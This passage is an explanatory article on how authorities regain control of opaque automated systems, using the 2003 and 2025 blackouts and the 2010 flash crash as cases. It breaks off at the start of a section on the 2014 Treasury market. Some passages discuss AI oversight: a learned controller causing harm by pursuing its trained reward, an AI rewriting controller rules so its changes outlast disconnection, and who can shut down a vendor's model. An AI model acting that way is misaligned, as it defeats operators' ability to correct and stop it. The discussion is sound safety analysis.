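# How governments try to regain control of opaque autonomous systems in industry and infrastructure

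## What regaining control of an automated system involves

Automated control systems open valves in water mains, balance electricity supply and demand, set railway signals and match buyers with sellers on stock exchanges. An autonomous system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. When it begins to act in ways its owner did not intend, regaining control means stopping it, overriding it or running the process some other way. Usually the owner manages this alone. Governments intervene when the owner cannot, when the failure spreads beyond one company, or when the public loses something it cannot do without for long.

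Regaining control is harder when a system is opaque, meaning that those responsible for it cannot tell why it acts as it does. An engineer who finds a stuck valve knows what to repair, but if a program keeps commanding the valve to shut and no one can discover why, the engineer also has to decide whether to trust the program's next command.

Regaining control of an automated system depends largely on whether anyone can stop it without causing more damage than the system itself would, whether anyone can find out why it acted as it did, and whether someone has both the authority and the skill to step in. Meeting one of these conditions does not guarantee the others. For example, a plant may have a working stop button that no official has the right to press, and a company may halt its product in seconds and still not know a year later what went wrong.

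### The layers of an automated plant

Operational technology is the computers and networks that run physical equipment. A small pumping station, for example, lifts treated water from a reservoir to a tank on a hill, from which it flows down to a town. Sensors measure the tank's level and the pressure in the pipe. A programmable logic controller (PLC), which is a small industrial computer, reads the sensors and switches the pumps and valves by fixed rules, such as starting the pump when the tank falls below 40 percent and stopping it at 90 percent. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this a control loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). Each cycle of a loop takes between milliseconds and minutes, and NIST notes that people may be unable to keep up reliably with the faster loops.

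Many hazardous plants have a separate safety system, with its own sensors and logic, that puts the process into a safe state when a reading crosses a set limit. Designers traditionally kept this system physically apart from the ordinary controls so that a failure in the controls could not disable it. Some newer products let the two communicate or combine them in one device. A small pumping station might have only a pressure switch that cuts the pump's power before the pipe bursts.

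Operators watch many such stations from a control room, perhaps miles away, through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the software that gathers readings and sends commands. A utility might add a program that decides when to pump so as to buy electricity at the cheapest hours. If that program's behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation, rather than from rules that engineers wrote, it is a learned controller. Learned controllers already work in some chemical plants and data-centre cooling systems, but direct control is not the typical industrial use of AI. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in six other countries, lists mostly more modest uses on the plant floor, such as spotting faults early and predicting maintenance.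 It places large language models mainly in the business network above.

A person can step in at every layer. Operators can disconnect the optimiser, and the PLC then returns to its fixed thresholds. The only change the town notices is an eventual rise in its electricity bill. Operators can also override a setting from the control room. If they no longer trust the control room's computers, someone can drive to the station, turn a selector switch to manual and start the pump there, or close a valve with a handwheel. Each step down relies on less software and needs more people. The safety system is the exception, since operators may need to trigger it but should be very reluctant to switch it off.

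Disconnecting an AI system fully restores control only if the conventional controls beneath it still work as their engineers left them. An optimiser that only suggests a pumping schedule doesn't change the programmable logic controller's rules, so disconnecting it removes its influence. If an AI system can rewrite those rules, its changes may remain after operators disconnect it. CISA and its partners therefore advise operators to limit active AI control without a human in the loop, and to make sure that every process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual operation. They advise this partly because problems with a system that acts directly on equipment can escalate before operators know of them.

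### Safe states and manual fallback

A safe state is a condition, such as stopped or idling, in which a system can sit without causing harm. The pump's obvious safe state is off, but that is safe for the town only for the hours it takes the hill tank to drain. After that, taps run dry and fire hydrants lose pressure. This example illustrates why NIST advises organisations to measure a response plan against the service they provide, not just against the computer that failed.

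Electricity grids have less of a buffer against disruption than a water tank provides. NIST describes a scenario in which a grid operator loses the communications network behind its SCADA system, which takes a large generator offline. The resulting imbalance causes cascading failures that black out a wide area and cut power to services including water treatment. Whether one system can be stopped safely can therefore depend on how connected systems are relying on it at that moment.

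Where stopping is no answer, the alternative is manual fallback: the equipment, procedures and trained people needed to run a process without the automated system. It does work. In July 2021 criminals got ransomware onto a SCADA computer at a water utility in Maine, and the utility went back to controlling critical processes by hand, according to CISA's *Incident Response Guide* (2024), which the agency produced with the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for the water sector. But the Maine staff still knew how to do it. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment safely without it, and they count the upkeep of human training among the benefits of keeping people in the decision. A fallback that exists only in a binder is worth little. (The binder does matter: NIST wants response plans on paper or on an offline machine,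 where an attacker cannot reach them.)

### Sources of opacity

*How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), by Jenna Burrell of the University of California, Berkeley, has become a standard account of opacity. It distinguishes three sources of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy, where a company or state withholds the workings of a system. The second is lack of technical skill, where the code may be open to inspection but most people cannot read it. The third is machine learning itself, because a trained model combines so many inputs and internal quantities, in a form so unlike human reasoning, that even its makers, with full access, may be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. Burrell used modest examples, such as spam filters and handwritten digit recognition.

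The distinction matters to a government because the remedies differ. A legal order may overcome secrecy, and hiring or borrowing experts may supply the missing skill. Neither makes it possible to read a neural network's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. At the pumping station, the utility may get access to the vendor's files and find someone able to study them, then learn that the vendor's own engineers do not know why the program let the tank run low.

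CISA and its partners say that poor explainability makes troubleshooting harder and recovery slower, among other effects. They leave open whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate for industrial plants. They also note that developers usually build randomness into language models, so the same input does not always produce the same output. An investigator who replays the inputs from the time of a failure may therefore not reproduce it.

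Burrell's account covers one system at a time, but another kind of opacity arises when many programs interact. Suppose fifty utilities buy the same optimiser, and each copy waits for cheap electricity. When the price drops, all fifty start their pumps, demand jumps, the price rises and all fifty stop. Each log shows a program working correctly, so no single log reveals the cause. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure from Australia's national science agency, argues that shared models, common data and synchronised automation can spread a failure between organisations by routes that a map of physical connections would miss. Its worked example, an AI assistant that gives a grid operator a plausible but unsafe switching recommendation, is hypothetical. The mechanism does not require advanced AI, since simple trading programs can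 interact in the same way.

### The order of a recovery

Suppose the learned controller at the pumping station begins to let the tank fall too low at night. The utility's operators first have to notice the problem, ideally from an alarm on the SCADA screen but otherwise from complaints about weak taps. This can take a while. At a Californian water utility in 2021, ransomware was in the system for about a month before three SCADA servers displayed its message, according to CISA. A learned controller can also go wrong gradually, as conditions drift away from those in its training data, and the early signs may look like the effects of a dry week.

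The utility's engineers and the vendor then compare logs to try to determine whether the cause was a faulty level sensor, a break-in, or a controller saving electricity exactly as its training rewarded it for doing. Establishing who or what caused an incident, and whether anyone intended it, is called attribution. If a break-in looks likely, the FBI investigates and CISA can help with technical analysis. CISA and its partners tell operators to log an AI system's actions under its own identity, separate from those of people and ordinary machines. Otherwise, investigators may be unable to tell whether a person or the AI gave the order.

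Operators often have to isolate a system before they know why it failed. The utility cuts the controller's link to the station, but if the model runs on the vendor's servers, only the vendor or its cloud provider can shut down the model itself. NIST describes responses ranging from doing nothing to a full shutdown. It warns that isolating a system can itself harm operations or safety, so it recommends a quick risk assessment of the plant first. The utility must also choose between restoring service as fast as possible and preserving the evidence that would explain the failure. A utility that supplies a town will be tempted to choose speed, which is one reason causes go unexplained.

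With the controller cut off, the operators either hold the station in a safe state while the tank still has water, or run the pump by hand or under the PLC's old rules. The utility may need extra staff to check readings in person. If the tank empties anyway, local emergency managers have to find another water supply for the town.

The utility and its suppliers have to repair the system. If an intruder has altered the software, restoring a clean backup may fix it. Restoring a backup doesn't help when the fault lies in what the controller learned, because the backup contains the same weights. The vendor then has to retrain the model or withdraw it.

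The last step is the decision to restart, which belongs to the utility's management, though a state regulator may first want proof that the water is safe to drink. Engineers who know the cause can test the repair, at least on a bench, but if they don't know it, restarting is a risk they would be sensible to limit. What Thapa and colleagues call bounded deployment would suit this case. The AI system returns with narrow permissions, limited connections, a way to undo its actions and human approval at important points.

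### Who may give the orders

In the United States, federal agencies divide the response to a cyber incident at a water utility by task. CISA leads "asset response", which means helping the victim protect and restore its systems. The FBI leads "threat response", which means pursuing whoever carried out the attack, and the EPA is the agency responsible for the sector. The federal guide that describes this arrangement does not require anyone to act. During containment and recovery, the utility carries out its own plan while the federal partners concentrate on messaging, information sharing and assistance, according to the summary in Municipal Sewer & Water's *Federal Agencies Release Cyber Incident Response Guide for Water Wastewater Systems* (2024).

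A lead agency directs other agencies in an emergency, but it does not automatically have authority over the plant's owner. NIST points out that private owners operate many critical infrastructures. The owner, whether a company or a town, holds the logs, passwords and spare parts, and employs the people who know the plant's faults. Emergency services have a well-tried method for working across such boundaries, the incident command system. It puts one commander in charge of objectives at the scene, or a joint command where several bodies have legal responsibility, and gives everyone else a defined role under that command. The system settles who coordinates, but the power to seize a control room has to come from statute, and statutes vary a great deal.

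An interagency task force is a temporary body that brings several agencies together on one problem, usually without taking over their legal powers. It can pool experts, agree on one account of the facts and stop agencies from making contradictory requests of a company. To compel the company, a member agency has to use a power it already had, and if no member has the relevant power, the task force can only ask the company to cooperate.

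Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI governance has focused mostly on prevention and neglected the capacity to respond together when prevention fails. No single actor has authority or control across all the domains involved, and the key conversations may take place for the first time during a crisis. He proposes a public registry where AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would file their response plans for specific scenarios in advance. The registry is untested, and his case rests on analogy with nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and critical infrastructure, which developed their routines over decades. He concedes that AI incidents are harder to categorize than reactor faults or outbreaks. Still, the pumping station example suggests that he is right about the timing, since a utility needs to know who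 can switch off the vendor's model well before the tank is half empty.

### The evidence available

The guidance from NIST and CISA sets out what experienced agencies think operators should do, but it contains few records of what happened when operators did it. Official investigations of blackouts and market crashes give much more detail, including reconstructed timelines and specific decisions. The older ones concern ordinary software following rules that people wrote, so they can show how hard it is to stop a fast, interconnected system and to assemble the people who understand it, but they are not evidence about how AI models behave. The record for learned systems is more recent, and much of it comes from the companies that run them. Simulated crises let researchers watch officials make choices, but the facts of those crises are invented.

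All of these are only partly comparable to the hardest case, a critical service run entirely by a learned AI system that its owner can no longer direct. The blackouts come closest in physical scale and in the number of authorities involved, and they have the fullest public record.

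## Two blackouts and the joint investigations that followed

Shortly after four in the afternoon on 14 August 2003, power failed across much of the north-eastern United States and the Canadian province of Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. Some parts of the United States waited four days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost to the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Investigators traced the start to northern Ohio, where a utility's alarm software had stopped working nearly two hours earlier with no indication that it had failed.

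### How a grid comes apart

Electricity is hard to store in bulk, so generators have to produce it at the instant customers use it. Grid operators have little control over its route, because current spreads over every path open to it. When one transmission line drops out, its current shifts at once to the remaining lines, which heat up and sag. If a line comes too close to a tree, current jumps to the ground, and a protective relay disconnects, or "trips", the line in under a tenth of a second.

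The standard defence is to run the grid so that it could lose any one line or generator and keep working. In 2003, the industry's rules gave operators 30 minutes after a loss to make the grid able to withstand another. Operators can do this by changing the output of power plants or, if that is not enough, by load shedding, deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the rest supplied.

### FirstEnergy's control room

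FirstEnergy operated the grid around Cleveland and Akron. Its operators relied on GE's energy management system to collect SCADA readings and raise an alarm whenever equipment changed state or passed a limit. Three other organisations could see part of the same grid. American Electric Power (AEP) ran a neighbouring network, and PJM coordinated AEP's area. The Midwest ISO (MISO) was FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, responsible for watching the wider region and warning of trouble.

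MISO was the first to lose its overview of the grid, when its program for estimating the state of the regional grid began giving poor results at about 12:15 because its model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst corrected the model but forgot to turn the program's five-minute schedule back on and went to lunch. After further problems, the program was not fully working again until 16:04. Meanwhile, at 13:31, a large generating unit on Lake Erie shut down, and FirstEnergy had to import more power.

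The last valid alarm in FirstEnergy's control room came at 14:14. The rest of the energy management system still gathered accurate readings and sent them to AEP and MISO. The operators could have found those readings by going through many screens, but they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

Unprocessed events piled up behind the stuck alarm program. The main server failed at 14:41. A backup took over its programs, including the stuck one, and failed at 14:54. Each failure triggered an automatic page to FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08, saw it pass its start-up checks and believed they had fixed it. They had not told the operators about the failure and did not ask them whether the alarms were working again. While both servers were down, a screen that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take 59 seconds.

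At 15:05 a 345-kilovolt line, one of the main routes into the Cleveland area, tripped after touching an overgrown tree. It was carrying only 44 percent of its rated load. Another line hit a tree at 15:32 while carrying 88 percent of its rated load, and a third tripped for good at 15:41, at 93 percent.

Other people noticed that something was wrong and phoned FirstEnergy's operators. AEP called at 14:32 about a brief trip on a line the two companies shared, and again at 15:19 with confirmation from its own equipment. FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm for the trip and did not pursue it. From about 15:35 power plants reported voltage spikes, and one operator thought the trouble might be "somebody else's problem". At 15:42 an operator finally told the computer staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick."

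The computer staff and the operators then discussed shutting down and restarting the whole energy management system. They decided against it because by then the grid looked precarious, nobody knew how long the restart would take, and the operators would have had even less to work with until it finished. That night FirstEnergy and GE concluded that only a full restart would fix the system, and early the next morning it did.

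By now load had shifted to smaller 138-kilovolt lines, sixteen of which eventually failed. At 16:05:57 another 345-kilovolt line, Sammis-Star, tripped although no tree was near it. The overload was so severe that its relay reacted as it would to a short circuit. The Task Force judged that no human intervention could have stopped the cascade after that. Protective equipment disconnected lines and generators to prevent damage, and each disconnection put more strain on those that were left. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

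The Task Force's engineers calculated that shedding 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's demand that afternoon, would have averted the blackout. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for doing this, and its operators did not try it by hand because they never declared an emergency.

MISO's authority was also in doubt, because FirstEnergy had not signed the agreement that would have put it under MISO's direction. The Task Force thought MISO should have given the orders anyway. It also recommended that operators who shed load under approved guidelines be protected from liability and retaliation. These operators may never be able to prove that cutting power to a city prevented a larger blackout.

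### The race condition

For weeks, no one knew why the alarm program had stalled. Many people suspected a connection to the Blaster worm, which had begun spreading across the internet three days before the blackout. Blaster could not have infected GE's system, which did not run on Windows, but the company did not immediately rule out that the worm had played some part.

About half a dozen GE employees, working with FirstEnergy and the consultancy KEMA, reviewed the roughly one million lines of code that handled alarms. They found a race condition, a fault in which the outcome depends on the exact timing of two processes. Mike Unum, a manager at GE Energy, explained it in The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug*. Both processes needed to write to the same data. The code should have made one wait for the other, but an error let them write at the same time, and the corrupted data sent the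 alarm program into an endless loop. The two writes had to fall within milliseconds of each other, and Unum said the system had run for more than three million hours at GE's customers without this happening.

A fault like that is hard to catch by running the program normally and waiting. In a laboratory in Florida, the team inserted delays into the code and fed alarms into the program. The delays gave the two processes much more time to collide, and the engineers had reproduced the failure about eight weeks after the blackout. GE then sent a fix to more than 100 utilities around the world.

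Unum doubted that more testing would have found the bug beforehand, and Tom Kropp of the Electric Power Research Institute agreed that some faults will always get through. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, thought they were too lenient toward the industry. He argued that makers of critical systems were ignoring a large body of research on building robust software.

Even if Unum was right about testing, FirstEnergy could have noticed that its alarms had stopped without finding the bug. Scores of routine alarms would normally have printed during the hour and a half when operators received none, according to *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the July 2004 report of the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), then the industry's voluntary standards body. FirstEnergy had no check that would have reported a failure of the alarm program itself. Its staff told the Task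 Force that the program had failed before, though not in the same way.

### The inquiry by two governments

President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Jean Chrétien set up the Task Force the day after the blackout. The US energy secretary and the Canadian natural resources minister chaired it, and its members included the US secretary of homeland security and the heads of the energy and nuclear regulators in both countries. State and provincial representatives, federal employees and contractors did the detailed work in three working groups, on the electric system, nuclear plants and security.

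Much of the expertise came from the industry under investigation. NERC supported the electric system group with its own staff, the staff of its regional councils and more than 100 volunteers, and utilities as far away as California lent people. This was probably unavoidable, because few people outside the industry could have understood the evidence. The inquiry therefore relied on an organisation whose rules and audits it was investigating, although the Task Force criticised both at length.

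The investigators visited control rooms, interviewed staff, reviewed logs and recorded phone calls, and inspected the trees. At the site of the 15:05 trip, they used relay data to locate the fault and found the remains of a felled tree with burn marks more than 35 feet up. The conductor above it hung at less than 47 feet. FirstEnergy's flights over its lines that spring had recorded fewer problems than in earlier years, which led the Task Force to conclude that inspectors could not judge clearances properly from the air.

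Putting the events in order was slow because many recording devices had clocks that disagreed, and the team had to fit thousands of pieces of data together by hand. The Task Force later asked regulators to require recorders synchronised by GPS. Computer simulation was even harder. By the time of the final report, the simulations had covered events only up to 16:10:40, and the Task Force warned that it might never completely prove its account of what followed.

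The Task Force released an interim report on 19 November 2003, fourteen weeks after the blackout, and its final report in April 2004, after public meetings in Cleveland, New York and Toronto and two technical conferences. The final report named four groups of causes. FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council had not understood how weak the grid around Cleveland and Akron was, especially in its voltage. FirstEnergy's operators had not recognised that conditions were deteriorating. The company had let trees grow too close to its lines, and the regional coordinators had failed to give it useful help.

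The software bug explains only part of one of these causes. FirstEnergy's operators had no simulator training for emergencies and no wall map showing which lines were out. They kept separate handwritten logs, and one operator worked across the hall from the others. NERC wrote that "blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose" and attributed the blackout to decisions, actions and failures to act by people and organisations. The two inquiries did not entirely agree on the causes. The Task Force included FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its voltage problems, while NERC classed it as a serious deficiency that had not set off this blackout.

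The consultants who studied FirstEnergy's tree-trimming found it normal for the industry and concluded that normal practice was inadequate. Inquiries into large blackouts in 1965 and 1996 had found much the same failings, and NERC admitted that it had no systematic way of tracking whether anyone acted on such findings.

### How the standards became law

In 2003, NERC could write reliability rules but could not enforce them. It also did not know in detail who was breaking them, because its regional councils withheld that information, citing confidentiality. The Task Force said the most important of its 46 recommendations was that the US Congress should make the reliability standards mandatory and enforceable.

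The Task Force had no power to do this itself. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, announced its first policies in response on 14 April 2004, nine days after the final report. But penalties for breaking the standards needed a statute, which Congress provided in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The act created the role of an Electric Reliability Organization, which would write and enforce standards under FERC's supervision.

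The two governments meanwhile kept the Task Force in existence to check on progress, a sensible response to the history of forgotten recommendations. In September 2006 the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006) described a compatible system of mandatory standards taking shape in both countries, with a joint government group to deal with cross-border questions. Three years after the blackout, several of the recommended changes to standards were still unfinished, and the Task Force handed them over to the new organisation and its regulators.

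### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of continental Spain and Portugal lost power. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that the cascade lasted about 90 seconds and cut off 25,638 megawatts of demand in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal. In Ohio, an hour had passed between the first 345-kilovolt trip and the start of the cascade. In Spain, once power plants began to disconnect, there was no time to assemble anyone or for any official to use emergency powers over the grid.

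In Spain voltage rose, whereas in Ohio it had sagged as lines failed. Grid operators keep voltage within limits partly by managing reactive power, a component of alternating current that does no useful work. Generators and other equipment can supply reactive power, which raises voltage, or absorb it, which lowers voltage. When voltage goes too high, protective settings disconnect generators to prevent damage. If those generators were absorbing reactive power, voltage climbs further and more generators disconnect.

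Spain's government set up its own committee, which reported in June 2025 that the grid had too little voltage control on the day of the blackout. The committee faulted both the planning by Red Eléctrica, the company that runs Spain's transmission grid, and power plants that had not regulated voltage as required. Red Eléctrica blamed the plants in its own report, published the same week.

A 2017 EU regulation already provided for an expert panel after a blackout this severe, so the European inquiry, unlike the American one, did not need a head of government to create it. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up the panel on 12 May 2025. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the panel's chairs came from grid operators in Austria and Hungary, which the blackout had not affected. The other members came from transmission operators, regional coordination centres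 and energy regulators, and included engineers from Red Eléctrica and its Portuguese counterpart. TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout* records that the same severity rating also led Europe's regional coordination centres to start their own investigation.

The panel published a factual report on 3 October 2025 and its final report on 20 March 2026. It found no single cause. ENTSO-E's (2026) summary of the final report lists grid oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, differing voltage regulation practices, rapid cuts in output and generator disconnections. Together these drove voltage up quickly and set off the cascade. It was the first blackout in continental Europe's grid in which generators disconnected one after another as voltage rose.

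These findings did not settle who was to blame. Spaniards had been arguing since the blackout about whether the country relied too heavily on renewable energy, and Maturana and Blackburn (2026) reported for Euronews that the government and some experts rejected that explanation. Red Eléctrica denied any wrongdoing after the report came out, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*. The company had a seat on the panel but could still deny wrongdoing because the panel's task was to find technical causes and recommend improvements.

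The panel took almost five months, from 12 May to 3 October, to collect the data and reconstruct the events. ENTSO-E's *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025) explains that the data came from generating units, large electricity users, and transmission and distribution companies. ENTSO-E's published correspondence includes a letter to the Spanish energy ministry about data collection and a formal request for data to Red Eléctrica, although one of the company's engineers was on the panel.

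Some of the evidence came from makers of solar equipment rather than electricity companies. Their data showed that many inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, had switched off because of high voltage. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*, a secondhand account, adds that small solar installations could be sensitive to high voltage even when the transmission grid was within its limits. An operator watching only the transmission grid could therefore have missed the problem.

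ENTSO-E's summary does not mention confidentiality or proprietary models of generator controls as a limit on the panel's analysis. This is weak evidence that they caused no difficulty, since a short summary might well omit such a problem. The panel recommended closer data exchange between companies in the power system. In the 2003 investigation, the documented problem was inaccurate models. NERC found that companies had not checked their models of generators and customer demand against real measurements, which frustrated engineers trying to simulate the blackout.

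### What investigators could do afterwards

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, several groups each had part of the information needed to explain what was going wrong. AEP knew that a shared line had tripped, staff at a nuclear plant could see the voltage jumping, and MISO had received signals from the circuit breakers at the first failed line without recognising what they meant. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that two servers had gone down. The investigators could later put the phone calls and logs from all these groups on a single timeline. They could also test different amounts of load shedding on a model, which nobody could have done on a live grid. GE's engineers could slow the alarm program down to make it fail again, while FirstEnergy's operators had needed it to run at full speed.

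The Iberian panel could spend months studying a sequence that had lasted about 90 seconds. It could compare the protection settings of different generators, bring in records from companies that had no part in running the grid, and examine whether each generator had contributed to voltage control as it should have. During the cascade, the generators were disconnecting too quickly for anyone to make these checks.

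Both sets of investigators also had the advantage of studying a failure that was over. Operators had restored the grid, partly with electricity from neighbours whose own systems still worked. In 2003 power from adjoining grids sped up the recovery. In 2025 hydroelectric plants and connections to France and Morocco helped, according to *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025) from ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators. Even so, Digital Substation reports that restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

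## The 2010 flash crash and the 2014 Treasury market swing

GE's engineers could eventually find the fault behind FirstEnergy's alarm failure because it was in a single program written by one company. Investigators of a market crash have no single program to examine, because thousands of firms send orders to the exchanges, many through their own trading programs, and each firm keeps its code private. An exchange logs the orders it receives, but the log doesn't show why a firm sent an order or what the firm was doing on other exchanges.

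As with fifty utilities whose pumps all start when electricity is cheap, a violent fall in prices can come from many simple programs reacting to one another, with no error in any of them. (The same kind of opacity arises when many AI agents act together, as they did in one of the breaches of 2026.)

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices dropped about 5 percent in five minutes and recovered over the next ten. The fall briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, and traders soon called it the flash crash. Two federal agencies investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

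### The sell order

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The E-mini trades only on one electronic platform, run by the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Traders post offers to buy or sell at stated prices, and the offers wait in an order book until someone accepts them. Buy-side depth is the number of contracts that traders in the book are offering to buy. When it is low, even a modest sale pushes the price down.

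Market depth was already shrinking that day, as bad economic news from Europe unsettled traders. Buyers had orders in place for about 100,000 contracts in the morning and fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, according to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC adviser.

At 14:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It used an automated program set mainly to keep its sales at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the sales went through. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes this account from the joint report by SEC and CFTC staff. The sale was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of the year.

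The rule treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. That is often reasonable, but volume also rises when short-term traders, who try not to hold much for long, pass the same contracts among themselves. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts on the four days they studied, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. The traders had to resell most of what they bought, which added to volume, and the program responded by selling faster.

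By 14:40 buyers had outstanding orders for only 15,000 contracts, and about four minutes later for roughly 1,000. Most traders could not see this decline because the exchange published orders only at the ten price levels on either side of the last trade, and Berman says depth close to the current price had held steady for most of the afternoon. The gap between the best offers to buy and sell also stayed narrow while prices fell.

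### The five-second pause

At 14:45:28 the exchange's computers stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. CME had set up this safeguard to interrupt chains of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price falls to a chosen level. One such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. If a chain would move the E-mini by more than six index points, the system suspends all trades. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders, and the market reopens with the same kind of auction that starts each trading day.

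The price steadied when trading resumed at 14:45:33 and soon began to rise. No one at the exchange had to find out who was selling or why, and no official had to give an order. The pause did not stop the mutual fund's program, which sold about half its contracts after 14:45, while the price was recovering. The pause seems to have helped by giving buyers time to return, although a single episode can't show that the price would have kept falling without it.

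It covered only one contract on one exchange, however, and many individual stocks had their worst minutes after it. The firms that usually stood ready to buy had set their own limits on losses, positions and risk, and falling prices were now triggering those limits. Many of these firms could not tell whether the prices they saw were real or a data error, and they cut back or stopped trading. Each firm was being prudent, but together they took buyers out of the market while sell orders kept arriving.

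Shares in Procter & Gamble were down 23 percent in one minute and 36 percent in the next, then rose by more than 25 percent within five minutes. Between 14:40 and 15:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 14:40 levels. Many of the orders came from ordinary investors. Some securities sold for a penny or less. By 15:08 most prices were back to normal.

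Berman compares the firms' uncoordinated pauses to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits, so many people cannot see the field. The SEC's first remedy was to make the pauses simultaneous. Within months it approved a trial of circuit breakers, automatic halts that stopped trading in a stock on every US exchange for five minutes if its price had moved by 10 percent in the previous five. They halted trading in about a dozen stocks over the summer. Berman reported broad industry support for a refinement that would block trades outside a moving price band and halt a stock only if its price did not recover by itself. US exchanges began phasing in such bands in 2013.

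A circuit breaker can work without anyone understanding the fault because a short halt in trading does little damage. The contracts and shares still exist, and traders can use the time to decide what to do. Even in a market, though, stopping was safe only when everyone stopped at the same time. An electricity grid can't be shut off for five seconds in the same way, and a driverless car that stops in the wrong place can block a street, as later happened in San Francisco and Wuhan.

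### Reconstructing the afternoon

The agencies took almost five months to explain about half an hour of trading. They published a preliminary report after 12 days and their final report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

The CFTC gathered its data in a few weeks because the E-mini trades on one exchange. The SEC needed a dedicated team for three months to collect comparable records for stocks, which trade on many exchanges, each with its own formats and databases. Its staff wanted to see every order, who had sent it, and how it had moved between exchanges, but no one held such a record. Even matching a trade to the price on offer at the time was hard. People in the industry warned the staff that reconstructing events to the millisecond was impossible, so they mostly worked minute by minute, although many of the firms they were studying traded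 in milliseconds.

The combined data showed that buyers vanished from the stock market after the E-mini fell. To learn why, teams of 20 or more SEC staff interviewed exchanges, brokers and trading firms, up to three or four times a day. The staff first suspected technical causes, including a New York Stock Exchange mechanism that briefly halts automatic trading in a volatile stock, and a decision by other exchanges to stop sending orders to one of their rivals. The firms that had withdrawn generally said that neither had kept them from trading, and that they had pulled back because they did not trust what they were seeing. No order log would have contained that explanation. The SEC could get it only because people had set the limits and could say what they had been thinking.

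### Disputes over the cause

Berman said the evidence didn't support claims that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, had caused the crash or that they steadied prices. In the stock market, 17 such firms accounted for 40 to 50 percent of trading by value on the day of the crash, about the same as on the surrounding days. They accepted as many offers from other traders as they made. In the 15 minutes before 14:45, their programs shifted from neutral to selling, roughly in line with everyone else, and many traded less afterwards.

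Kirilenko and colleagues studied the E-mini using confidential records of every trade by every account on 6 May and the three days before. They compared second-by-second changes in each group of traders' holdings with changes in price. Traditional market makers tended to buy as the price fell and sell as it rose, but this relationship changed during the crash. High-frequency traders tended to buy just before the price rose, probably because they could accept an outdated offer before a slower trader withdrew it. They kept trading this way as prices collapsed and the market had far fewer buyers. As far as these data can show, their programs did not malfunction on 6 May.

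It is less clear how much responsibility high-frequency traders bear for the crash, and Kirilenko and colleagues changed their emphasis as they revised their paper. They concluded in an early version that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made prices more volatile. The published abstract says only that the traders' pattern of trading did not change. The paper is also not an independent check on the official account, because the agencies based part of their report on its preliminary analysis.

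Outsiders disagreed even about how the mutual fund placed its sell orders. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund never submitted orders designed to execute immediately. Two academics, Menkveld and Yueshen, later found that about half of its sell orders were designed to do so.

In April 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in London, with spoofing. A spoofer places large orders that they plan to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply and demand. The CFTC, which brought its own civil case, said that Sarao's orders on 6 May had contributed to the imbalance between sellers and buyers. He pleaded guilty in 2016. His plea established that he had manipulated the market, but not how much he contributed to the crash. The 2010 inquiry had not identified him. The data that Kirilenko and colleagues used could not have exposed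 him, because they covered only completed trades, not cancelled orders.

### The Treasury market on 15 October 2014

Four years after the flash crash, the market for US government bonds had a similar swing. *Just Released* (2015), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, explains that this market, worth $12.7 trillion at the time, finances the government and is one of the main channels for monetary policy.

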